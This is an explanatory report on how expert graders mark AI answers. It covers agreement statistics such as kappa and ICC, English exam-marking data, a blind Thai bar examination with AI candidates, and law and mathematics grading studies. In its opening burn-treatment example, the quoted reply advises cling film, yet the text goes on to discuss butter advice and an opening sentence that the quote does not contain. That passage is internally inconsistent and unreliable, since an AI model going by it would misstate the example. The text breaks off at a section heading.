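# How expert human graders mark AI answers: agreement, written comments, and the treatment of omissions and style

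## What graders are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

In expert grading, people with professional knowledge of a subject judge how good an AI system's answers are. Doctors grade medical advice, for example, and lawyers grade legal analysis. Many published claims about what AI systems can do are based on these marks. The value of the marks depends on what the graders had to judge and whether another qualified person would have given the same answer the same mark.

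A computer can mark a multiple-choice test unaided, but open-ended answers are harder to mark because they can be right in many wordings and wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's regulator of school exams, Williamson (2026) notes that marking even a two-sentence answer means recognising when differently worded sentences mean the same thing. The hardest questions to mark draw a wide and unpredictable range of responses. AI answers are also usually fluent whether or not they are correct, so a reader without subject knowledge gets little warning of a mistake.

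A grader is anyone who judges an answer, and an examiner is a grader qualified to mark a real examination. Most graders work from a mark scheme, also called a rubric, which is a written guide to what earns marks. Some also get a reference answer, an example of a good answer to mark against.

### Accuracy, completeness and style

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot what to do about a burn from a hot pan and gets this invented reply:

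> You can treat a pan burn by holding it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then covering it loosely with cling film.

The butter advice is a commission, meaning wrong or harmful content that is present in the answer. The reply also leaves out when a burn needs a doctor, for example when it is larger than the person's hand. This is an omission, meaning needed content that is absent. The opening sentence gives no advice and is a style fault, meaning a defect of wording, length, tone, order or layout that leaves the content unchanged.

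Accuracy is whether an answer's content is correct, and completeness is whether the answer contains everything it needs. Removing the part about butter would make the reply accurate but no more complete.

What counts as an omission or a style fault depends on what somebody has decided the answer needs. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) studied the marking of short university tests. An AI grader was instructed not to deduct marks for leaving out complex-number solutions, because the course dealt only with real numbers. In a course that covered complex numbers, the same gap would be an omission. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reproduces a creative-writing mark scheme from the GCSEs, the national examinations that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland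 take at about 16. The scheme gives 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for "technical accuracy", which covers vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. A doctor marking an answer would overlook faults in these as matters of style, but they are a large part of what an English examination tests.

### The forms a judgement can take

The simplest form is one overall mark, but matching marks can hide disagreement. Two graders might each give the burn advice 5 out of 10, one deducting for the butter and the other for the missing advice about doctors.

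Separate scales, such as one for accuracy and one for completeness, show that difference if researchers report them separately. Both examiners gave the sample essay in the GCSE dataset 19 out of 40, but that total combines content and technical marks, so it doesn't show whether they split the marks the same way.

Another approach is to break the mark scheme into criteria that the grader judges separately, usually yes or no. "Advises medical care for large burns" would be one criterion, and the reply fails it. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses this approach. School and university mathematics has long used a related method that awards points for steps. For finding the highest common factor of 84 and 126, a GCSE pupil earns one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. A list of criteria makes omissions easy to record,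 because a missing item earns nothing. It also limits the grader to what the list's author thought of. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues criticise one of their own early keys for giving 4 points out of 10 to "factoring correctly" in a problem about limits. The AI grader awarded those points for any factorisation, including irrelevant ones.

Graders can also mark errors directly in the text, for example by highlighting "rub butter into it" and labelling it dangerous. This produces the most specific record of an error of commission, but it works poorly for omissions because there are no words to highlight.

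Finally, a grader can read two answers side by side and choose the better one. People often find this easier than giving a score, but the choice doesn't show how good either answer is. If a second reply recommended toothpaste instead of butter, the grader would still pick one, even though both are bad advice.

### Agreement on a yes/no verdict

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Let *a* be the number of answers that both graders pass, *d* the number that both fail, and *b* and *c* the numbers on which they split, one in each direction. With *N* answers in all:

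P = (a + d) / N

Luck accounts for some of that agreement. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, a guide written for veterinary eye specialists, give the example of two coins: toss them together and they match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The rate of agreement to expect by chance, E, follows from how often each grader uses each verdict:

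E = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means the graders agree perfectly, 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

The correction can be drastic. Imagine two doctors who each read the same 100 AI answers and label them safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
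|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 92 answers, so P is 0.92. Chance agreement is (95 × 95 + 5 × 5) / 10,000, or 0.905. Kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Two people who each labeled five answers unsafe at random would agree on roughly 90 of the 100, only slightly fewer than the doctors did. If the doctors had still agreed on 92 answers, but judged 46 of them safe and 46 unsafe, kappa would have been 0.84.

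Kappa can be low even when graders agree often, if one verdict is rare. Kowalska and colleagues describe two specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because they rarely judged a dog unfit. When the researchers artificially balanced the two verdicts but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers who marked pupils' short answers as correct or incorrect agreed about as often (87%), with a kappa of 0.75.

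Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it either to one outcome really being much more common or to a grader favouring one verdict. Kappa can be negative while raw agreement stays high, as in a scenario from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. If the two doctors had never both marked the same answer unsafe, they would still have agreed on 90 of the 100 answers, but kappa would have been −0.05.

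The low kappa is still the more informative figure if the goal is to catch unsafe answers, since the doctors flagged nine answers between them and agreed on only one. But kappa alone does not show whether graders disagree often or one verdict is just rare. One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict. For "unsafe" the formula is 2d / (2d + b + c), which gives 20% for the doctors; the equivalent figure for "safe" is 96%. Another is an adjusted kappa, 2P − 1, which ignores how common each verdict is and comes to 0.84 here. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such figures alongside kappa, not in place of it. They also warn against comparing kappas between studies with different mixes of verdicts, and against relying on verbal labels. Their kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on another.

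### Agreement on marks and scales

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so 7 against 8 is as bad as 0 against 10. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. In the usual quadratic version, the penalty for two marks *i* and *j* is proportional to (i − j)², so a gap of four marks costs sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Then:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

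Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa: one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from the pooled marks of all the graders, while kappa uses how often each grader gives each mark. Alpha therefore works with any number of graders and with missing marks, and the researcher can choose a measure of distance that suits unordered labels, ranks or numerical scores. Like kappa, it falls below 0 when graders disagree more than chance predicts.

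The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a different idea. Marks vary for several reasons: the answers differ in quality, some graders are stricter than others, and there is a remainder that consists of differing opinions about particular answers plus ordinary slips. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between answers. Writing V for each amount of variation (the statistical variance), the figure for a single grader is:

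ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(graders) + V(remainder)]

If the three amounts are 6, 2 and 4, the ICC is 6/12, or 0.50. Many studies, however, average the marks of several graders and report the ICC of the average. Averaging over *k* graders divides the two unwanted amounts, 2 and 4, by *k*. With four graders, the ICC is 6 / (6 + 6/4), or 0.80. The individual graders are no more reliable than before, so 0.80 is the right figure for a ranking that uses the mean of four marks, but not for someone relying on one doctor's opinion.

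Consistency versions of the ICC leave out V(graders) because a strict grader still puts the answers in the right order. On the same numbers, the single-grader figure is then 6/10, or 0.60. The same marks can therefore yield 0.50, 0.60 or 0.80, so "an ICC of 0.80" is hard to interpret unless the study names the version used.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on which answers are graded. When all the answers are about equally good, V(answers) shrinks and the ICC drops, even if the graders are just as careful. This is a risk when comparing several strong AI systems.

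### Severity and disagreement about particular answers

The amounts called "graders" and "remainder" in that formula correspond to problems with different cures. Here three invented graders mark four answers out of 10:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Answer 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Answer 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 7 |

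Grader B gives every answer two marks fewer than Grader A. This is severity, a steady tendency to mark lower than others across all answers, and adding two marks to everything B gives removes the disagreement. Grader C has the same average as A, but their marks are uncorrelated, so comparing averages would not reveal the disagreement. This kind of disagreement is case-specific, meaning that it depends on the particular answer and the particular grader, and no adjustment of C's marks as a whole will remove it. Discussion, a clearer mark scheme or more graders might help.

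Disagreement over particular answers can cluster where the mark scheme gives no guidance. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners reached an alpha of 0.75 on ten answers that the official rules covered clearly, but −0.34 on five answers to a question where the rules left a gap.

*Marking consistency studies*, by Holmes, Morin and colleagues at Ofqual, offers evidence on how much of the disagreement among experienced examiners comes from differences in severity. For each of 23 examination papers from 2016 and 2017, a team of up to about eight examiners all marked the same 100 scripts. The researchers then simulated splitting each script's questions among different examiners, so that one strict examiner could not lower the marks across a whole script. This reduced the spread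 of script marks by only about 10% on average, with reductions of 15% in English language and 2% in mathematics. One would expect a larger reduction if consistent severity were the main cause of disagreement, but this inference is loose because a paper made up of a few long essays leaves little room for differences between examiners to average out.

### Why agreement does not show that graders are right

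Agreement is evidence that graders apply the same standard, but that standard can be wrong. For example, two graders with no medical training might both pass the answer that recommends butter, and their agreement would raise every statistic above.

Expertise reduces that risk but does not remove it. On one history paper in the Ofqual study, taken at AS level (the first year of sixth-form study), examiners' marks were on average higher than those of the principal examiner, the person in charge of the paper's marking, by 11% of the marks available. The group may have drifted, but the marks alone cannot show who was right. Holmes and colleagues could not rule out drift among the principal examiners themselves, since the study took place about eight months after the live marking. Seniority also made little difference. Team leaders and ordinary examiners both marked 2% above the principal examiner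 on average, though team leaders' marks varied slightly less.

Graders can also agree because they share a habit, not because they read the rules the same way. On one of the university mathematics questions, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that both human graders had applied an extra marking step that was not in the key. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira accept in *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 Ofqual report, that when most examiners settle on a mark different from the senior examiners' "definitive" one, the definitive mark may be wrong. Williamson applies the point to AI graders, for which agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity (that the marks reflect what the assessment is supposed to measure).

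Disagreement between graders also doesn't mean that one of them made a mistake, because some answers could legitimately be given different marks.

### The baseline: examiners marking human scripts

We can't call graders of AI answers unreliable without knowing how reliable examiners are with ordinary exam scripts. English school exams provide unusually good data on this, collected under conditions that favour consistency. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most examiners are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching and 10 years' examining experience. Each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting. During on-screen marking, most exam boards also insert "seeds", which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. Examiners who stray too far from the agreed mark may have to stop and retrain.

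The most recent large dataset comes from Fox and colleagues at the company Medly AI. It contains 32,534 real student responses to 328 questions, and two qualified examiners marked each response independently. The researchers computed quadratic weighted kappa for each question, then averaged the results, weighting each question by the marks available. Average agreement between the two examiners was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in the pooled sciences and 0.65 in English language. The English figure is the least certain because it is based on 899 responses to eight questions. The questions come from Medly's own mock examinations, not official papers, and Fox and colleagues note that two examiners cannot represent all examiners.

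Agreement varies even within mathematics. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had pairs of experienced graders mark 30 responses to each of six university questions by hand, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 depending on the question.

Ofqual's 2018 report uses far more data, about 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them seeds. Rhead and colleagues took the difference between each examiner's mark and the definitive mark on each question, and combined these differences to estimate the likely error on a whole paper. They then used the grade boundaries to calculate the probability that a candidate would receive the grade the definitive marks would give. Holmes and colleagues used a more direct measure, the standard deviation of examiners' script totals around the principal examiner's totals, as a percentage of the marks available.

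| Subject | Weighted kappa between two examiners (Fox and colleagues) | Average probability of the definitive grade on one paper (Rhead and colleagues) | Spread around the principal examiner's mark, by exam board (Holmes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.8–2.0% |
| Chemistry | 0.69 (sciences pooled) | 0.86 | – |
| Physics | 0.69 (sciences pooled) | 0.81 | – |
| Biology | 0.69 (sciences pooled) | 0.79 | 4.0–4.5% |
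| Economics | – | 0.58 | 7.6–9.6% |
| English language | 0.65 | 0.52 | 6.3–11.7% |
| English literature | – | 0.51 | 8.9–15.8% |
| History | – | 0.51 | 10.2–14.8% |

Mathematics is well ahead on all three measures, and essay subjects are behind. The measures differ on the sciences, which are close to English on kappa but close to mathematics on grades. This must be partly because kappa here describes single questions, whereas grades depend on whole papers, where errors partly cancel out. Ofqual's calculation also treats automatically marked questions as perfectly marked, and it is less affected by small marking errors when the grade boundaries are further apart.

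Marking errors cancel out further when a qualification combines several papers. The probability of receiving the definitive grade then ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade is above 0.95.

Researchers and examiners have disputed what these figures mean. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood read values of about 74% for economics and 56% for history off Ofqual's chart, weighted all the subjects by their number of candidates, and arrived at the claim in the title. Sherwood argues that a script has a range of legitimate marks and that a grade is unreliable whenever the range straddles a boundary, which does not imply that examiners are careless. Tom Harvey, an experienced examiner, objected in a comment that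 the data came from seeded questions and not from blind re-marking of whole scripts. He is right about the method, but his objection does not clearly favour either side. Holmes and colleagues found a spread about a third larger than the seeds had suggested (7.1% of the marks against 5.2%), and they thought their own figure was probably a little too high and the seeds' figure possibly too low. Even so, "wrong" is a poor word for a grade that another competent examiner might have changed. Rhead and colleagues similarly note that comparison with a single definitive mark is a stringent test, and that the probabilities would be higher if the data recorded other legitimate marks.

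An AI answer several paragraphs long, on a question with no single correct wording, is more like an exam essay than an answer to a question such as finding the highest common factor of 84 and 126, so essay marking is the more useful comparison for its graders. Rhead and colleagues reviewed international studies of questions worth six marks, many of them essays, and found that examiners agreed exactly on 46% to 75% of marks and were within one mark of each other on 87% to 98%. English examiners were broadly in line with this, and their consistency hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. Two graders who often differ by a mark on a long AI answer are therefore doing about as well as trained examiners.

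## Blind marking of AI answers in examinations

The simplest way to see how examiners treat AI answers is to mix them with ordinary scripts without telling the examiners. The examiners then apply the same standard to every script, and their opinions about AI can't affect the marks. Measuring agreement also requires that no examiner sees the marks others have given. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking law answers, cites evidence that a grade already on a script shifts the next grader's mark toward it, so two marks may match only because the second grader saw the first.

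### Eight AI candidates in a Thai bar examination

The Thai bar examination qualifies people to practise law, and anyone who wants to become a judge must pass it. Candidates write long answers, which examiners mark out of 10. Early in 2026 Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran a mock version with three questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two people preparing for the real examination sat the mock paper under supervision, writing by hand for up to three hours. Eight AI systems answered the same questions, with one attempt at each and no search or other tools. They were told to write flowing legal prose like a student's handwritten answer.

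The researchers copied the AI answers into the same booklet format that the human candidates had used, gave every candidate a number and shuffled the booklets. They did not tell the examiners that any candidate was an AI.

All three examiners were practising legal professionals who had experience marking the bar examination. They wrote the questions and reference answers before anyone sat the test, so the questions could not have been in any AI system's training data. Each examiner then marked all 50 answers to one question.

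| Candidate | Question 1 (examiner A) | Question 2 (examiner B) | Question 3 (examiner C) | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
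| Average of the 8 AI systems | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Average of the 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The AI systems averaged about one mark more than the people, a small difference compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 5.28 for the AI systems and 4.65 for the people). As a group, the AI systems therefore ranked in the middle. The best two scored one mark less than the best person. Three of the eight AI systems reached the usual pass mark of 15, although the paper's text reports only two. Fifteen of the 42 people passed.

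One examiner marked all the answers to each question, so that examiner's severity affected people and AI systems alike. Severity therefore can't explain why the AI systems did better than people on questions 2 and 3 and worse on question 1, though it may partly explain why everyone's marks on question 1 were low. When B and C later marked some of the same answers, A's marks were the lowest of the three. For question 1, A gave one candidate 0, while B gave 4 and C gave 3.

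### The eight-tier mark scheme

The examiners used the Thai Bar Council's official mark scheme. An examiner first decides whether the candidate's conclusion matches the reference answer, and then how good the reasoning is. Based on both, the examiner places the answer in one of eight tiers, each with its own range of marks.

| Quality of the reasoning | Conclusion differs from the reference answer | Conclusion matches the reference answer |
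|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 (tier 1) | 0–1 (tier 4) |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 (tier 2) | 2–5 (tier 5) |
| Acceptable | – | 5–6 (tier 6) |
| Good | 2–4 (tier 3) | 7–8 (tier 7) |
| Very good | – | 9–10 (tier 8) |

The marking scheme gives reasoning a lot of weight. A candidate who reaches the right conclusion by unusable reasoning gets at most 1, while one who reasons well but reaches the wrong conclusion gets at least 2. The scheme does not define "unusable", "acceptable" or "good", or say how much a missing legal provision should lower the mark, so examiners rely on their training and experience.

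### Item C1: the right conclusion without the decisive section

Question 2 was about an electrical goods company whose shareholders had replaced its directors. The company had registered the change, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette, its official journal. In the first part, two of the former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. Can the seller make the company pay? In the second part, two of the new directors order refrigerators and the company refuses to accept the goods, arguing that the new appointments had not yet appeared in the Gazette. Can that seller claim damages?

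The answer to both parts is yes, and the reference answer gives each part five marks. In the first part, section 1023 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code normally lets a company rely on a registered change of directors. Under an exception in section 1023/1, however, the company cannot use the directors' lack of authority to avoid paying someone who dealt with them in good faith. The exception applies because the seller had no reason to know about the change.

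The paper's main example, item C1, is one candidate's answer to this question. The candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts. On the first, the candidate argued that the unpublished change did not put outsiders on notice, that buying refrigerators was within the company's line of business, and that the law therefore protected the seller. The candidate never named section 1023/1. (The paper describes the answer as arguing from section 1023, but the only section cited by number in the published translation is section 66, on a company's purposes.)

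Examiner A gave this answer 1 out of 10, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8.

All three graders accepted the conclusion, which put the answer in the right-hand column of the mark scheme, but they disagreed about the reasoning. A considered section 1023/1 the decisive provision and thought that a candidate who did not state the exception had not shown why the seller wins. A therefore judged the reasoning unusable, which capped the mark at 1. B thought that the reasoning supported the conclusion and that the section was implicit in it. In B's view, the candidate had understood the key point, that the seller didn't know about the change, and had omitted only its legal label. B therefore considered the reasoning good but flawed, worth 7 or 8.

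The mark scheme permits both readings because examiners have to rate the reasoning as a whole. An examiner who thinks reasoning is usable only if it names the decisive provision would put the answer in tier 4, while one who considers this just one of several ingredients of good reasoning could leave it in tier 7. None of the three examiners used any of the tiers in between, which are worth 2 to 6 marks, for this answer.

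The graders also disagreed about whether anything was missing. B and C treated the absent section number almost as a fault of presentation, since they could find the substance of the rule in the candidate's own words. A treated it as an omission of the rule itself. A grader who wants to penalise omissions but forgive faults of style still has to decide which kind of fault a missing section number is.

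The scheme tells examiners to mark each issue separately when a question raises several, which is a reason to doubt A's mark. Section 1023/1 matters only to the first half of question 2, but a total of 1 leaves almost nothing for the second half, where the candidate's conclusion was also right. A's comment mentions only the missing section. A may have had other objections to the second half, but the published evidence suggests that this one omission decided the whole mark.

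A was at least consistently strict, giving 1, 1 and 2 to the three answers that the researchers classed as disputed. Nagl explains that German examination law lets examiners set different standards for the same task, provided that each examiner applies one standard to every script. By that test all three Thai examiners could have marked properly, but a candidate's result would still depend heavily on which examiner marked the script.

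### How far the Thai examiners agreed

All three examiners marked all 15 answers from five of the 50 candidates without seeing each other's marks, so the researchers could measure agreement.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (disputed) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C2 (disputed) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C3 (disputed) | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.08 |
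| Average of all 15 | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.30 |

Krippendorff's alpha for the 15 answers was 0.36. The five answers to question 2, which had an alpha of −0.34, lowered it. Without the three disputed answers, it rose to 0.73.

Most of A's apparent severity came from three scripts. A's average in the bottom row is about 1.6 marks below the other two, but on the 12 undisputed answers the gap was only about 0.7. Adding 1.6 to all of A's marks would put A almost a mark above B and C on the undisputed answers and still leave A about five marks below them on C1. Because the disagreement is case-specific, a rule stating how many marks to deduct for a missing citation would reduce it more than any adjustment for severity.

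Removing the answers on which examiners disagreed most is bound to raise agreement, so the figure of 0.73 shows where the disagreement lay but does not predict what a clearer scheme would achieve. A missing section number also may not explain all three disputes. On C2, A complained that the candidate had not dealt with the difference between registering the change and publishing it, and had reached the right conclusion by the wrong route, which is a larger fault than a missing section number.

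Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the 15 answers to 26 AI graders. None reproduced A's strict reading of the disputed answers, and 22 marked in or near the range that B and C had used.

With only fifteen answers and three examiners, the 95% interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, which covers everything from no agreement to a respectable level. The researchers deliberately left out a calibration round, in which the examiners would have marked some sample scripts together and compared results. They wanted to capture the disagreement that affects a study when it relies on one uncalibrated expert. If the examiners had discussed a few answers to question 2 beforehand, they might well have noticed the gap in the rules and agreed on how to fill it.

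The most serious limit for studying AI answers is that only one of the five candidates was an AI, Claude 4.6 Opus. People wrote 12 of the 15 answers, so the agreement figures mostly concern human scripts. The paper does not reveal who wrote C1. In the marking of the AI systems, 21 of their 24 answers each had only one reader.

### University examinations

In the best-known earlier experiment, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues entered AI scripts in real undergraduate psychology examinations at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They created accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 scripts across five modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Some examinations required four answers of up to 200 words, and others required a 1,500-word essay. GPT-4, a model now several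 generations old, wrote all the AI scripts. The researchers submitted its output unchanged, except that they removed stray reference lists and added minimal formatting to the essays.

The examiners were academic staff and trained PhD students who knew nothing about the study until it was over. They flagged four of the 63 AI scripts as suspicious, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. Nearly all who attended the debriefing had already known that AI threatened the examinations, and some had run questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with scripts they doubted.

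On average, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts. A full class spans about 10 percentage points. Only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI script. The AI scripts did worse than the students' only in the one final-year module, which had just three AI scripts.

One examiner marked each script. A moderator then read a random selection, plus any that had failed or that the examiner had flagged, to check that the marking was consistent and appropriate, but did not give a second, independent mark. Where several people marked a module, they first graded a few scripts together and settled their differences, a step the Thai study omitted. Scarfe and colleagues do not report how closely the examiners agreed, so the study does not show how reliable any single grade was.

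That gap affects individual grades more than the average, because one examiner's generous errors and another's harsh ones largely cancel out over some 60 scripts. But a bias that most examiners share, such as overrating fluent, well-organised prose, would not cancel out. It would raise GPT-4's average, and a second examiner with the same bias would have confirmed the inflated grades.

The human side of the comparison is also in some doubt, because the students took these examinations at home and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of them used AI too. The supervised, handwritten Thai examination avoided this problem.

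*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, from physics at Durham University. Human graders gave an average of 66.2 to essays by people and 66.4 to essays by AI. On coding work, they gave students an average of 64.3 out of 70 and AI 40.7. Graders can give equal averages and still disagree a great deal over individual essays, as the invented graders A and C in the previous section showed.

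### Law examinations

In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final examinations to o3, an OpenAI model, and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. The professors repeated the test a year later with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors suggested that AI performance on their examinations might have plateaued, but acknowledged that the result could be noise in a small sample.

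Evidence on law marking makes noise a very plausible explanation. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. If one professor's grades are about as reliable today as in 1968, marking alone could move several of the eight grades by a step. A grade on a curve also depends on how well that year's students did. The professors in the o3 study attributed its second-lowest grade to human error.

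The best evidence on agreement comes from Germany, where law students write long solutions to invented cases. For *BenGER*, a set of German law problems for testing AI, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected three blind reviews of each of 45 solutions. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI systems wrote the other 15. The reviewers scored ten aspects of each solution, from the correctness of the result to the use of legal terms, for a total out of 100. A formula converted the total to the German scale of 0 to 18, on which 4 is a pass.

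The highest and lowest of the three reviews differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100, or 5.2 points on the German scale, a gap that can separate a clear fail from a comfortable pass. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three.

Nagl and colleagues consider the 5.2-point gap comparable to what German examiners show on human scripts. They compare it with a mock examination in which 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average. But this gap tends to widen as more people grade a script, so 5.2 points among three reviewers indicates more scatter than 6.47 among fifteen. If the grades follow a normal curve, the standard deviation is roughly 3 points for the three reviewers and 2 points for the mock examination. The scripts and the graders were different, so this doesn't show that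 AI answers caused the extra scatter.

The researchers also had an AI grader mark the solutions. Its marks correlated less with the reviewers' average on the AI-written solutions (0.64) than on the human-written ones (0.76). The reviewers might have been less consistent on AI answers, but the difference could just as well come from weaknesses in the AI grader.

Nagl's review also covers two studies in which experts marked only AI answers to law examination questions. Agreement among three experts marking answers to Swiss university examinations was 0.49 (weighted kappa). Agreement among experts marking answers to Greek bar examination questions was 0.74 (alpha). Because the statistics and tasks differ, the higher figure doesn't show that Greek experts are more consistent. Both results are above the Thai panel's 0.36 and within, or just outside, the very wide interval around it.

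### A committee that separated substance from language

Overall marks rarely show what examiners thought of an answer's style. A Polish examination is more informative because its official committee marks substance and language separately. The examination selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, and candidates must write a judgment in an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) submitted three AI-written judgments after the real candidates had finished, so, unlike the AI answers in Thailand, these were not mixed in with human ones.

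| AI system | Substance (out of 90) | Of which: legal provisions (out of 30) | Language (out of 10) | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The committee gave two of the judgments 7 out of 10 for language and zero for their use of legal provisions, so it evidently did not let decent prose compensate for bad law. The marking scheme also limits how much style can raise or lower the total mark, since language is worth only a tenth of it.

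Some of what a layperson would call form counted as substance, because a court judgment needs elements such as signatures. Claude's judgment had no signatures, date or place of issue, and it departed from the Chamber's usual structure. The committee gave it 10 out of 20 for the construction of the judgment and gave GPT-4.1's properly signed ruling 18.

Bielik and Claude both received zero, the lowest mark, for legal provisions, but for different faults. Bielik repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them, which is mainly an omission. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited articles that do not exist, which is an error of commission and probably more dangerous in practice. Because the marks were the same, readers can't tell from them which fault the committee thought worse.

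To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no "cardinal" error, meaning one so fundamental that the judgment fails whatever its total. All three AI judgments contained such errors. A did something similar informally in Thailand, letting a single fault decide the outcome. Nagl reports that law examiners disagree about which errors should count as cardinal, and supports defining them before marking begins.

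The committee returned one set of marks for each judgment, so agreement among its members cannot be measured. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the judgments against criteria taken from the committee's documents. It gave each of the three judgments 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, while the committee had given each 0.

### Mathematics and missing steps

A missing step is easier to define in mathematics than in law. A pupil asked to show that a function has a maximum at x = 2 might show only that the slope is zero there. The function may well have a maximum at that point, but the slope is also zero at a minimum, so the argument has a gap. Markers of olympiad proofs apply the same principle and give little or no credit for a correct final answer without a valid argument.

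As in item C1, the conclusion was right but the answer omitted the decisive step. Mathematicians can check whether the conclusion follows without the missing step, but the Thai examiners had no similar way to tell whether the candidate had left out the good-faith rule or only its number.

For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten solutions by high-school students to 14 examination problems, on topics such as derivatives and conic sections. They had AI systems of varying ability write another 224 in the manner of students. Experts used the same process to mark both sets step by step.

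To check consistency, a second grader marked 50 of the student solutions without seeing the first marks. The two graders gave identical marks to 41 of them (82%) and never differed by as much as two marks. The mean squared difference was 0.18, which is consistent with nine disagreements of exactly one mark. This agreement is far closer than any in the law studies, probably because the scheme assigns marks to each step, so graders who agree that a step is missing also deduct the same number of marks. The check covered only student solutions, so it does not show whether the graders would have agreed as closely on the AI-written ones.

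Mao and colleagues also studied how human graders treat gaps, using the 64 student solutions on which an AI grader, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the experts by at least two marks. In 26, the disagreement was over how heavily to penalise an error, often because the AI grader gave partial credit for work after a calculation mistake where the experts followed the mark scheme. In 18, the AI grader failed to follow skipped steps or an unconventional layout. In the other 20, the experts deducted more for gaps in the logic, such as a condition that the student needed to establish but did not.

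## Expert panels that rate accuracy and completeness on scales

Researchers who study AI answers often write some questions, put them to one or more chatbots and ask a handful of specialists to rate every answer on numbered scales. Few studies use a real examination instead. The rating design is cheap, and most studies that use it are medical. Agreement within their panels ranges from perfect to no better than chance, often on tasks that look similar.

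### The accuracy and completeness scales

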